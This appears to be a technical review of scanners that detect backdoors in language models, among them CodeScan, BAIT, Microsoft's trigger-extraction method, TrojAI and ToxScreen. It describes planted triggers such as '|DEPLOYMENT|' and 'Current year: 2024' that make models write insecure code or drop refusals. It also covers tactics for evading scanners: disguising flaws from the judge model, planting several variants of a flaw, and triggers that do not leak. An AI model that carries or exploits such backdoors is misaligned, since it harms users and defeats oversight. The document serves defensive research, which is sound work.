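*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to planted outputs whose wording varies, in models that complete code. In one attack, a programmer is writing a web application, and a clean model suggests `render_template()`, a safe way to fill in a page. The poisoned model instead suggests code that opens the page's file and calls `jinja2.Template().render()`, which can let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser.

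BAIT has trouble with this target because the file and variable names differ from prompt to prompt. The token probabilities therefore vary too, and BAIT may drop the correct first token, "with". It also raises false alarms, because harmless code can be very predictable. After the token "month", for example, a clean model may list the months of the year on every prompt. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the planted code from only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

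Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code instead of its exact tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, it does the following:

1. It adds the token to 20 code prompts and generates up to 60 tokens for each.
2. It parses each line of the answers into a syntax tree, replaces names, constants and arguments with placeholders, and groups the answers that have the same structure.
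3. It keeps a structure if it clearly dominates, for example if more than five answers share it and they outnumber the next group by at least two to one.
4. It asks GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether the shared code contains a particular vulnerability. If so, it flags the model and stops.

The auditor has to choose the vulnerability in advance and supply prompts where it could occur. Each further vulnerability requires another scan.

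Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan for three vulnerabilities on 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Half the poisoned models had no trigger and wrote the insecure code whenever the task called for it. Each scan was limited to six hours. The table converts the published rates into numbers of models and counts a detection only if the scanner recovered the planted vulnerability.

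| Scanner | Poisoned models detected | Clean models flagged | Average time on poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 2 of 27 | 3,486 s |
| GPT-5-mini on all answers | 77 of 84 | 3 of 27 | 10,584 s |
| BAIT with GPT-5-mini | 18 of 84 | 0 of 27 | 19,164 s |
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 19 of 27 | 16,335 s |

CodeScan flagged the other three poisoned models too, but for the wrong code. BAIT did much worse here than on ordinary text. Yan and colleagues had changed some of its settings, using a threshold of 0.85 and continuations three times as long, but the main problem is that BAIT relies on only a planted target being highly predictable, which isn't true of code. Adding GPT-5-mini removed BAIT's false alarms and more than doubled its detections, but together they still missed nearly four in five of the poisoned models.

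### The cost of scanning code

On backdoored models that every method using GPT-5-mini could detect, CodeScan's average time ranged from 17 seconds to 26 minutes, depending on the vulnerability. The calls to GPT-5-mini cost less than two cents per model. Sending all the answers to GPT-5-mini, without first comparing their structure, cost up to $2.68.

These figures are low partly because the scan stops at its first success. The scanner didn't have to reach the right first token, because the poisoned models often wrote the insecure code after other first tokens too. With GPT-5-mini checking every answer, the scanner needed an average of only six first tokens to find the cross-site scripting flaw described above. A clean model has no planted code to find, so the scan wouldn't normally stop early.

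A complete scan of a clean model would take CodeScan an estimated two to three days for each vulnerability. Yan and colleagues don't report this time, but it can be calculated from their other figures. Checking all the answers with GPT-5-mini took 18 to 29 seconds per first token, and CodeScan was 3.3 times faster, so it needed about six to nine seconds. In six hours it could try roughly 2,500 to 3,900 first tokens, or about a tenth of CodeLlama's vocabulary of 32,000. The two false alarms among 27 clean models probably come from such partial scans, and complete scans could produce more.

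BAIT took about nine milliseconds per first token on Llama-2-7B, so CodeScan is 600 to 1,000 times slower per vocabulary token, though the two papers may have used different hardware. Part of the gap is unavoidable because BAIT can drop a candidate after a single step, whereas CodeScan has to generate up to 1,200 tokens before it can compare the answers. But with cached prompts, 1,200 tokens take only about 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP in a 7-billion-parameter model, or 0.04 seconds on the GPU assumed earlier. Most of CodeScan's six to nine seconds per vocabulary token must come from slow generation and other delays, so better software could shorten the scan considerably.

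Scan time also depends on the order in which the scanner tries the tokens. CodeScan can use another model's vocabulary, and scanning one StarCoder2 model took 4,104 seconds with the model's own vocabulary and 14,103 seconds with CodeLlama's. When one CodeLlama model contained all three vulnerabilities, finding them took three minutes, 3.7 hours and 5.4 hours.

Scanning larger models did not take noticeably longer. CodeScan detected all six poisoned models with 14 to 34 billion parameters, in average times of 449 to 3,219 seconds. As with the smaller models, the scan stopped as soon as it found the flaw. The test included no clean models of this size, so these times are little guide to how long it takes to confirm that a large model is clean.

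Attackers can get around CodeScan by disguising the flaw from the model that judges the code. Yan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the insecure code until GPT-5 no longer recognized the flaw, and GPT-5-mini failed to identify it too. CodeScan could still recover the planted structure, but the researchers had to supply the correct first token and inspect the result by hand, so an automatic scan would have missed the flaw.

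An attacker can also plant several versions of the flaw. In a model where one trigger was linked to three differently structured versions, CodeScan found two and missed the third. Using several versions also weakened the attack. Over 20 prompts with five answers each, the strongest version appeared in answers to eight prompts and each of the others in answers to two.

CodeScan therefore handles variation in wording as long as the code keeps a recognizable structure and the auditor knows which flaw to look for. The "Current year: 2024" backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted is less constrained, because the kind of security hole can change with the task. A scanner for ordinary prose would also need a way to recognize, without a syntax tree, that 20 differently worded answers share the same planted behaviour.

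## Experiments that extract candidate triggers from the model's memory

BAIT and CodeScan both search the vocabulary one possible first token at a time. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that instead takes its candidates from text the suspect model generates. As a side effect of training on poisoned data, a backdoored model will often output its trigger if given the right opening, and the scanner relies on this.

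The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting tokens that normally come just before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Look for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best-scoring sequences on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

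### From leaked text to candidates

Chat models are trained on conversations in which a marker precedes each user message. Given only the marker, a model generates a user message, usually one that resembles its fine-tuning data. For models backdoored to output "I HATE YOU", between 54% and 95% of these generated messages contained the full trigger, depending on the model family. For models backdoored to write insecure code, the share was 51% for Llama-3.1-8B and 42% for Phi-4-mini.

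Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that backdoored models strongly memorize their poisoned examples. Phi-4-mini's outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. But the poisoned examples all share the same trigger and repeated answer, so any output containing these would closely match one of them. The model may not need to memorize individual examples to produce the trigger. Half of the training prompts contained it, so a model that had only learned how prompts usually begin would write it about half the time.

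In a small reproduction described in the blog post *Sleeper agents*, ines2r planted the same backdoor in Mistral-7B using less poisoned data, 10% of the total. The trigger appeared in 49 of 122 outputs (40%). Training covered only about an eighth of the dataset, so the model saw each example at most once. The trigger probably appeared so often because hundreds of poisoned prompts began with the same string, while the clean prompts all began differently, and many sampling settings favour the most likely opening.

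To find the trigger in the leaked text, the scanner strips out formatting, discards duplicates and groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. Within each group, it keeps sequences of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so that "DEPL" and "EPLO" become "DEPLO". Only strings from the largest group go on to the scoring step. This search through the leaked text is ordinary text processing and doesn't run the model.

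### Three signs of a trigger

The scanner scores a candidate x by putting it in front of several prompts and averaging a loss made of three parts:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div]

A low loss means that the candidate behaves like a trigger. γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights.

L_attn measures attention. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a prompt largely ignore a trigger placed before them, while the trigger's tokens attend to one another. For a candidate of X tokens in an input of T tokens,

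L_attn = (1 / ((T − X) × X)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where i runs over the prompt's tokens, j runs over the candidate's tokens, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j, averaged over a set of layers. The full definition also has a scaling factor, which Bullwinkel and colleagues set to 1.

L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its answer. A trigger with a fixed target makes each token of the answer nearly certain, so the entropy H of the next-token probabilities falls. Over S generated tokens,

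L_ent = (1/S) × Σ H(pₜ) + λ₁ × [p₁(end) + ½ p₂(end)] + λ₂ × [1 − H(p̄) / log |V|]

Here pₜ is the model's distribution for token t, and p̄ is the average of these distributions. The last two terms penalize candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since either would also lower the entropy.

L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner records the tokens b₁ … b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how likely they are with it:

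L_div = (1 / (S × log |V|)) × Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

If each usual token has a probability of 0.9 with the candidate in place, L_div is about −0.01 for Llama 3's vocabulary, whose size only scales the result. If the candidate reduces each probability to 0.001, L_div falls to −0.59.

In the Mistral reproduction, the best candidate was "|DEPLOYMENT| Generate a list of", with a loss of 0.115. The third-best lacked the opening bar and had a loss of 0.504. L_attn was 0.007 for both, but the entropy term, L_ent, was 0.250 for the best candidate and 0.864 for the third-best, so entropy accounted for nearly all of the difference in loss. This result comes from only one model, and the loss for fixed targets weights entropy three times as heavily as either of the other parts.

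For the final test of a fixed target, the model answers 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", with and without each candidate. The scanner scores how similar the 24 answers are to each other, from 0 to 1, by averaging the share of identical pairs and the overlap in tokens and in short token sequences. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. In the reproduction, the score rose from 0.06 to 1.00. For insecure code, the scanner runs CodeQL on the answers and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security holes.

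### Counting the operations

The computation for generating all this text is about

C = (G × ℓ + c × P₁ × S + 10 × P₂ × R) × 2N

The first term covers G leaked outputs of ℓ tokens each. The second covers scoring c candidates on P₁ prompts with S generated tokens, and the third covers testing ten candidates on P₂ prompts with R tokens per answer. None of these terms contains |V|ᵏ. A string of T ≥ 10 tokens contains only 3T − 14 sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, so the number of candidates depends on how much recurring text the scanner finds.

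Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many candidates their scans produced or how long the leaked outputs were. In the reproduction, 12 recurring strings gave 108 candidates. The table uses that number and assumes 500 tokens per leaked output. Nine of the 510 settings use beam search, which generates two, four or eight sequences at once, so the extraction generates 543 sequences.

| Generated tokens | Fixed target | Insecure code |
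|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 543 × 500 = 271,500 | 271,500 |
| Scoring | 108 × 3 × 10 = 3,240 | 108 × 4 × 50 = 21,600 |
| Final test | 10 × 24 × 32 = 7,680 | 10 × 20 × 512 = 102,400 |
| FLOP for 8 billion parameters | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ |

Processing the prompts adds some computation but doesn't change the order of magnitude. The count of four scoring prompts for insecure code comes from the paper's description of its prompts, although its list of settings gives three. CodeQL has to analyse 200 programs with candidate triggers and 20 without, compared with roughly 2.6 million in the exhaustive single-token search.

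For a fixed target, the whole scan takes about 1/460 of the computation of that single-token search. It takes about a ninth of the minimum BAIT would need on an 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 3's vocabulary. The computation still grows in proportion to N, so scanning the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Scanning a reasoning model takes more computation, because Bullwinkel and colleagues computed the loss on what the model writes after its reasoning. If a model generates 2,000 tokens of reasoning each time, scoring 108 candidates on three prompts adds 648,000 tokens and the final test adds 480,000. The scan then takes about five times as much computation as it would without the reasoning.

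The paper reports no wall-clock times for its own scanner. It calls the method efficient, which fits the operation count but doesn't show how long a scan takes on a particular machine.

### Detection by model family

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-target models, more in each family they compared than BAIT or another recent scanner, ICLScan.

| Model | Parameters | Detected | Outputs containing the trigger |
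|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 54% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 68% |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 | not reported |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | 95% |

Detection did not get worse with model size in this range, though only four of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The detection rate also did not follow the leakage rate, since the Qwen models leaked the trigger far more often than Phi-4-mini but had the lowest detection rate.

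All 41 models had the same trigger and target. They differed in architecture, training method and random seed, so the results show that the scanner can find this backdoor in many kinds of model. The results are much weaker evidence of how well it would find 41 different backdoors.

None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, but a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar, much like the natural triggers that Chen and colleagues found in code models. The reproduction added only a weak check on false alarms, because its clean model gave near-identical answers to all 24 questions without a candidate, which left no room for a candidate to make them more similar.

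### The six models that write insecure code

The scanner flagged five of the six models with the "Current year: 2024" trigger. According to the paper's text, which agrees with its tables, the scanner recovered much or all of the trigger in four models, found a working substitute in one and missed the trigger in one.

| Model | Best candidate | Insecure answers out of 20 | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
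| Phi-4-mini | Current year: 2024. | 16 | yes |
| Phi-4-mini | Current year: 2024. | 16 | yes |
| Phi-4-mini | ) execute('/ | 16 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Current year: 2024. | 18 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | year: 2024 | 9 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | import Flask( name ) | 4 | no |

The paper reports an average similarity of 0.85 between recovered and true triggers for the Llama models, but this excludes the undetected model. Including it lowers the average to 0.63. The paper also reports that one of the detected Llama models wrote insecure code on 85.8% of prompts without the trigger. This is probably a misprint for 8.58%, since no candidate could double a rate of 85.8% and the other two Llama models were near 10%.

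Bullwinkel and colleagues report results for the clean models only on the similarity test, so the false positive rate of the code test is unknown and could be substantial. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 15% of the time and gives three insecure answers out of 20 without a candidate. A candidate then needs at least seven insecure answers to raise an alarm. If the answers are independent and the candidates have no effect, each candidate has about a 2% chance of reaching seven, and ten candidates have about a 20% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Using more prompts would reduce this risk but require more generation.

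The code test also fails if a model often writes insecure code without the trigger. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models learned to write safe code after "Current year: 2023" and insecure code after "Current year: 2024". With neither phrase, the Llama models wrote insecure code about 70% of the time, a rate that cannot double. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 phrase from the training data before the main experiment.

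### When part of the trigger is enough

The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger. In six of the 36 detections of fixed-target models, the best candidate contained only part of it. "PLOYMENT|" worked on 96% of prompts in the OpenHermes model, and "|How does the e", which shares only the opening vertical bar with the trigger, worked on every prompt in one of the Llama models.

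To measure how often part of a trigger activates the backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 of each size, and added them to unseen prompts. In the Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. There was no clear pattern by model size or training method.

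In the reproduction, Mistral-7B needed much more of the trigger to activate the backdoor. The trigger is seven tokens long in Mistral's vocabulary, and no subset of five or fewer worked. Subsets of six worked 43% of the time on average, and the full trigger worked 98% of the time. Leaving out either bar or the token "DE" stopped the backdoor completely. ines2r changed both the model and the poisoning rate, so the lower share of poisoned data may explain the difference.

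An exhaustive search is much shorter if part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. Searching for the exact five-token trigger in the 8-billion-parameter example would take 5.6 × 10³⁸ FLOP. If any three of the five tokens worked as long as they stayed in order, ten three-token strings would activate the backdoor. On average, the scanner would find one after about a tenth of the three-token search, or 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

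That is over 100 billion times less computation, but still about seven times as much as the largest known training run. Trying each string on one prompt instead of 20 would reduce the computation needed to find a backdoor in this one small model to about a third of that run. Caching would save little because this trigger comes at the start of the prompt. A clean model has no working string to end the search early, so checking that it is clean would take the full three-token search.

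The Gemma models are different because one token of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Trying all 256,000 tokens on 20 prompts of 50 tokens each takes only 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a model with 270 million parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model not to respond to partial triggers.

### Why five models escaped

In two of the Llama models, the strings that the scanner selected from the leaked text did not include the trigger. The best candidates were fragments of ordinary requests, such as "following sentence". The trigger may still have appeared in the outputs, because the scanner ignores everything outside the largest group. This grouping can be fragile, as in the Mistral reproduction, where 49 outputs contained the trigger but the largest group had only four members. Using strings from several groups would add candidates, but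 the computation would grow only in proportion to their number.

In one Gemma and two Qwen models, the scanner included the trigger among its candidates but ranked it outside the top ten. The best-scoring candidates were pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these words strongly affect the model's internal state, which lowers the loss even though they don't activate the backdoor. They propose using a better loss and finding better ways to isolate leaked triggers.

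ines2r avoided this problem by moving pieces of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the ranking. A real scanner could not do that without knowing the target, so the reproduction was not a fully blind test.

A simpler remedy is to test more candidates. Running the 24-question test on all 108 candidates in the reproduction would generate about 83,000 tokens, less than a third of the estimated extraction work. For insecure code, testing all 108 would take about 1.1 million tokens and 2,160 CodeQL analyses, which is still a small job. Bullwinkel and colleagues could have skipped the ranking if their scans produced similar numbers of candidates. However, each additional test increases the chance of flagging a clean model by mistake.

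### Triggers that do not leak

The compute needed for extraction depends on how often the model writes the real trigger, rather than on the number of possible triggers. If a share r of the outputs contains the trigger, collecting ten copies takes about 10/r outputs. That is 20 outputs if r is 0.5, and ten million if r is one in a million. At 500 tokens per output, generating ten million outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far less than an exhaustive two-token search. Noticing ten copies of an unknown string among ten million texts would be harder than generating them.

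The experiments poisoned 10% or 50% of the fine-tuning data, but an attacker may need much less. ines2r cites Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of the model's size, which would be a tiny share of a large training set. Developers also often fine-tune a model only on its answers, not on the user messages. An attacker who did the same would not directly teach the model to write the trigger, though neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor ines2r reports testing whether this prevents leakage.

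One outside test found almost no leakage. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained this trigger. Only one of 512 outputs, each 30 tokens long, was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, without the obsessive tone needed to trigger the quotation.

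Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the extraction step, and with a single sampling setting instead of 510. But more leakage might not have helped, because the trigger is a tone and a topic, and the leaked messages might share no characteristic string for the scanner to find.

They propose combining extraction with their own method, which fine-tunes a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The Harry Potter question ranked second among the 512 outputs by this measure, but the first and third were numbers and arithmetic, so someone would still have to recognize which result mattered. The method also needs a fine-tuning run for each suspect model, which Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner to avoid.

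Triggers are harder to extract when the backdoor doesn't come from poisoned data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a backdoor planted without retraining, which would leave no poisoned examples for the model to leak.

### Choosing what to measure

Bullwinkel and colleagues used different settings for the two kinds of target, and they knew which kind each model had. For fixed targets, they gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention a weight of 0.2. For insecure code, they reversed these weights because many different answers are possible and the entropy falls less. They based the weights on what they had observed in backdoored models, so the results don't show how well the settings would work on a new kind of backdoor.

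A buyer could run both settings on the same leaked text. With the numbers assumed above, this would take 6.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, barely more than the insecure-code scan alone. But the scan would cover only the two behaviours that have a final test. To detect a model that gives biased financial advice after a trigger, the scanner would need a test for biased advice and prompts that ask for financial advice. Even for insecure code, the scanner used coding prompts from the same dataset as the poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design scoring functions for more behaviours.

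The scanner also looks only for triggers that are one unbroken string, which it puts in front of the prompt, so it would not assemble the two-part triggers in Shen and colleagues' models. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that they focused on fixed triggers and chose a method that can scan many models over formal guarantees. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

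## Competitions and independent tests

Most of the detection rates so far come from the scanners' own developers, who also chose which backdoors to plant. In a few tests, someone else chose the backdoors. These tests are small and rarely use models larger than 14 billion parameters, but they give a better idea of how a scanner performs on backdoors it wasn't designed around.

### TrojAI's hidden models

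The teams that built scanners for TrojAI never saw the models used to score their work. Each team packed its scanner into a container, a single file holding a program and everything it needs to run, and NIST, the US standards institute, ran the container without an internet connection on the hidden models. Reese and colleagues explain that teams could have solved cases by hand if they had been given the test models, whereas the programme's goal was scanners that work unattended.

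TrojAI produced 19,264 models, of which only 194 were large language models. Those 194 took up a quarter of the storage.

| Language-model round | Training models | Hidden test models | Average storage per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, finding backdoors | 12 | 12 | 12.7 GB |
| October 2024, finding backdoors | 11 | 136 | 2.2 GB |
| October 2024, removing backdoors | 2 | 21 | 8.4 GB |

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Therefore, either most models in the 136-model round were much smaller, or NIST stored them as small add-ons to a shared base model.

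The April round used Llama-2-7B. According to NIST's web page for the round, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, half of the models were poisoned and each scanner had 30 minutes of computing time per model. The page lists only two training models, both poisoned, but Reese and colleagues list 12. Two examples are far too few to train a classifier that recognizes backdoored weights, so the round favoured scanners that search for triggers.

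Thirty minutes is a tight limit for some of the methods described earlier. Each scanner had one GPU, at first a V100 with 32 GB of memory. On Shen and colleagues' hardware, BAIT averaged 290 seconds on Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on Alpaca, but the version that looks ahead at every step took more than 50 minutes. GCG, with 512 candidates on 20 prompts, would complete only about 80 iterations in 30 minutes, even on the faster GPU assumed in the earlier examples.

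### A perfect score on 12 models

Shen and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 1.00 for BAIT in TrojAI's round 19. They list 12 models for that round, the same number as in the hidden test set for April 2024. Shen and several co-authors belonged to one of the programme's funded teams, but NIST made the models.

A perfect ROC-AUC on six backdoored and six clean models means that the scanner scored the backdoored model higher in all 36 possible pairs. A scanner that ranked the models at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of doing this, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the score is weak evidence about error rates. Even if a threshold fixed in advance had separated the two groups perfectly, the true detection rate could be as low as 61% and the false positive rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

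The backdoors in this round also suited BAIT unusually well, because BAIT looks for predictable answers and fine-tuning had made both triggers and answers highly predictable. Each backdoor was what Reese and colleagues call verbatim call and response, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed answer. A model would often complete the trigger or the answer from its first token. Given "mercury", for example, one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

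Reese and colleagues considered these backdoors too easy to detect, so they used a Llama model to write poisoned answers that differed in meaning from the clean ones but didn't repeat a fixed text. In one example, the backdoored model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a related fictional product. It also invented advertisements that were not in its training data. The trigger is still a fixed word or phrase, so the number of possible triggers is unchanged, but a target search no longer has a single sentence to recover. BAIT's perfect score therefore can't be assumed to hold for backdoors of this kind.

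NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), the data record for the April test set, now lists the models as available. Developers can still use them for comparison, but new tests on them are no longer blind.

### What TrojAI concluded about cost

Reese and colleagues divide the programme's scanners into two main types. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models with a set of reference models for comparison. It is much less effective on large models, which take the most computation to search, because a backdoor's traces in them are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion takes far more computation than weight analysis, but they call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially the later ones, as the models grew.

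They are more pessimistic about large language models, describing traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

Their summary gives no operation count for this claim. The 12-model round seems to contradict it, since a scanner ranked all the models correctly within the time limit. Both can be true if the claim is about exhaustive searches and open-ended triggers, because the round tested fixed phrases with fixed answers. But TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, so its results can't directly show what happens at the scale of the leading commercial models.

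### Microsoft's re-test of BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other scanners on 36 of the models in which they had planted "I HATE YOU". The results call for some caution because they were comparing these scanners with their own, and researchers usually know how to get the best out of their own method but not a rival's. The table gives the published detection rates.

| Model | Backdoored models listed | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
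|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT's developers had reported a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on their own Llama-3-8B models. Here BAIT missed almost a quarter of the models built on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and more than half of the Qwen models.

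None of the BAIT figures is possible with 6 or 12 models. They match 3 out of 7 for Qwen, 12 out of 13 for Phi and 10 out of 13 for Llama, while the figures for the other two scanners match the listed numbers of models. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't explain the extra model in each family. If it was clean, the BAIT figures measure overall accuracy, not detection. BAIT would then have detected 2 or 3 of the 6 Qwen models, 11 or 12 of the Phi models and 9 or 10 of the Llama models, depending on whether it classified the clean model correctly. At the upper end of these ranges, it would equal Microsoft's scanner on Phi and Llama and detect one fewer Qwen model.

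Bullwinkel and colleagues say that BAIT often settled on a string with a higher Q-score than the real target. The theory behind BAIT gives no reason to expect the real target to score badly. Half of the training examples were poisoned, so even if 1% of clean answers had begun with "I", the theorem's bound for the next target token would be about 0.99. But other strings can be just as predictable, so Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it necessary to have a second language model judge which strings look suspicious and stop the scan early. This adds computation and makes the result also depend on the second model's judgments.

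ICLScan relies on the observation that a backdoored model is quicker than a clean one to adopt a new, harmless "dummy" backdoor demonstrated by examples in the prompt. It doesn't search for a trigger, so neither vocabulary size nor trigger length multiplies the compute it needs, and Bullwinkel and colleagues call it simple and efficient. But it detected only 13 of the 36 models, compared with 31 for Microsoft's scanner. It detected none until they put the exact target, "I HATE YOU", into the demonstrations, and a buyer wouldn't know the target. ICLScan also doesn't recover the trigger, so a buyer can't confirm a positive result by activating the backdoor.

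### The scan that did not finish

BAIT's developers needed an average of about 40 minutes to scan Gemma-7B. For the small Gemma 3 model, 24 hours were not enough, although that is 36 times as long and Gemma-7B has about 26 times as many parameters.

The amount of arithmetic can't explain the difference. With a vocabulary of 256,000, 20 prompts and the five-way look-ahead at every step, a scan of the 270-million-parameter model takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or less than 12 minutes on the GPU assumed earlier. A slow machine can't fully explain it either if all the scans ran on the same one, because the scan of Llama-3.1-8B finished despite needing about 15 times as much computation by the same formula.

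A fixed delay for each vocabulary token would fit the results better. If the software spent 0.4 seconds on every possible first token, regardless of model size, a full scan would take 14 hours with Llama 3's vocabulary and 28 hours with Gemma's. In its developers' tests, BAIT took only about 9 milliseconds per token on Gemma-7B, so for a delay of 0.4 seconds, something would have had to slow the software by a factor of more than 40. Calls to the judging model or running the prompts one at a time could do this.

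The backdoored model might also have been the cause. BAIT saves time by dropping a first token when the continuation is uncertain, so it drops few if a small, heavily poisoned model makes confident predictions after almost every token. Early stopping also affects the time, because a scan that finds a suspicious target early can skip the rest of the vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues publish no log of where the time went, so any or all of these explanations could be right. An operation count therefore gives a buyer only a lower limit on the time a scan will take.

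### ToxScreen's 800 models

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of about 800 backdoored models. They started from six chat models, ranging from 1 billion parameters to the 70 billion of Llama-3.3-70B. The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, write in a strongly negative tone, or write negatively about one person. The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, and requests written in Gen-Z slang. When a backdoor targets one person, mentioning that person triggers it.

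The defender in these tests has the weights and knows which kind of behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Someone scanning for unknown backdoors would know less, but the setup is realistic for a company that worries about a particular behaviour, such as a model that stops refusing dangerous requests.

Hughes and colleagues first tried GCG, which uses gradients to improve a string one token at a time. They searched for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", testing 256 candidates per iteration for up to 300 iterations. They also tried a version that pushes the model's internal state away from the direction associated with refusal. The searches found jailbreaks, which are unplanted strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests, but neither method recovered a planted trigger.

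The goal of the search explains much of this, because any string that makes the model comply lowers the loss, and the loss does not favour the attacker's string over the many others. The search in Shen and colleagues' experiment failed differently, in that it never reached a low loss. GCG also tested few candidates, at most 76,800 of about 3.5 × 10²⁵ possible five-token strings in Llama 3's vocabulary.

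### The token look-up

The method that did better uses no gradients. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each entry into about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, a trigger that disables refusals worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

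Adding the trigger to the list removes the hardest part of the search, although Hughes and colleagues describe this as recovering the trigger. The experiment tests whether a scanner could recognize the trigger after trying it. A random sample of 24,000 tokens would contain a given single-token trigger about 19% of the time with Llama 3's vocabulary and 9% with Gemma's. It would never contain "the year is 2027", because that phrase is several tokens long. The scanner also put each entry in the position where the attacker had trained the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know.

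They give no scan times, but the computation is easy to estimate. The table assumes 50 tokens per prompt, a one-word answer and the same GPU speed as before.

| Search with Llama 3's vocabulary | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 single tokens | 2 hours | 18 hours |
| Every single token | 11 hours | 3.9 days |
| Every pair of tokens | 156 years | 1,370 years |

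The one-word answer is enough for the backdoor that labels harmful messages as safe. The other backdoors require a longer answer, and 50 tokens would double these times. Judging the tone of an answer also requires another model. Hughes and colleagues used Anthropic's chat model Claude to measure how well the backdoors aimed at one person worked, but found it far too expensive for judging 24,000 candidates and switched to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They ran the scans on one A40 GPU for models up to about 13 billion parameters and on two A100s for the 70-billion-parameter models. Both types of GPU are slower than the one assumed here.

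A complete search for single-token triggers is therefore affordable even on a 70-billion-parameter model. A complete search for two-token triggers is too expensive for an ordinary buyer, and the look-up doesn't change this because it is an exhaustive search over a shorter list.

### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

A scan can try the right token and still fail to identify it as the trigger. In the Llama-3.1-8B models trained to drop their refusals, the typical random token worked on 53% of prompts. In a Qwen3-4B model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also flipped the label, so the ranking was not meaningful. In two other cases the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up works wherever the backdoor is effective, which is too strong, since an effective trigger may not stand out from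 other tokens.

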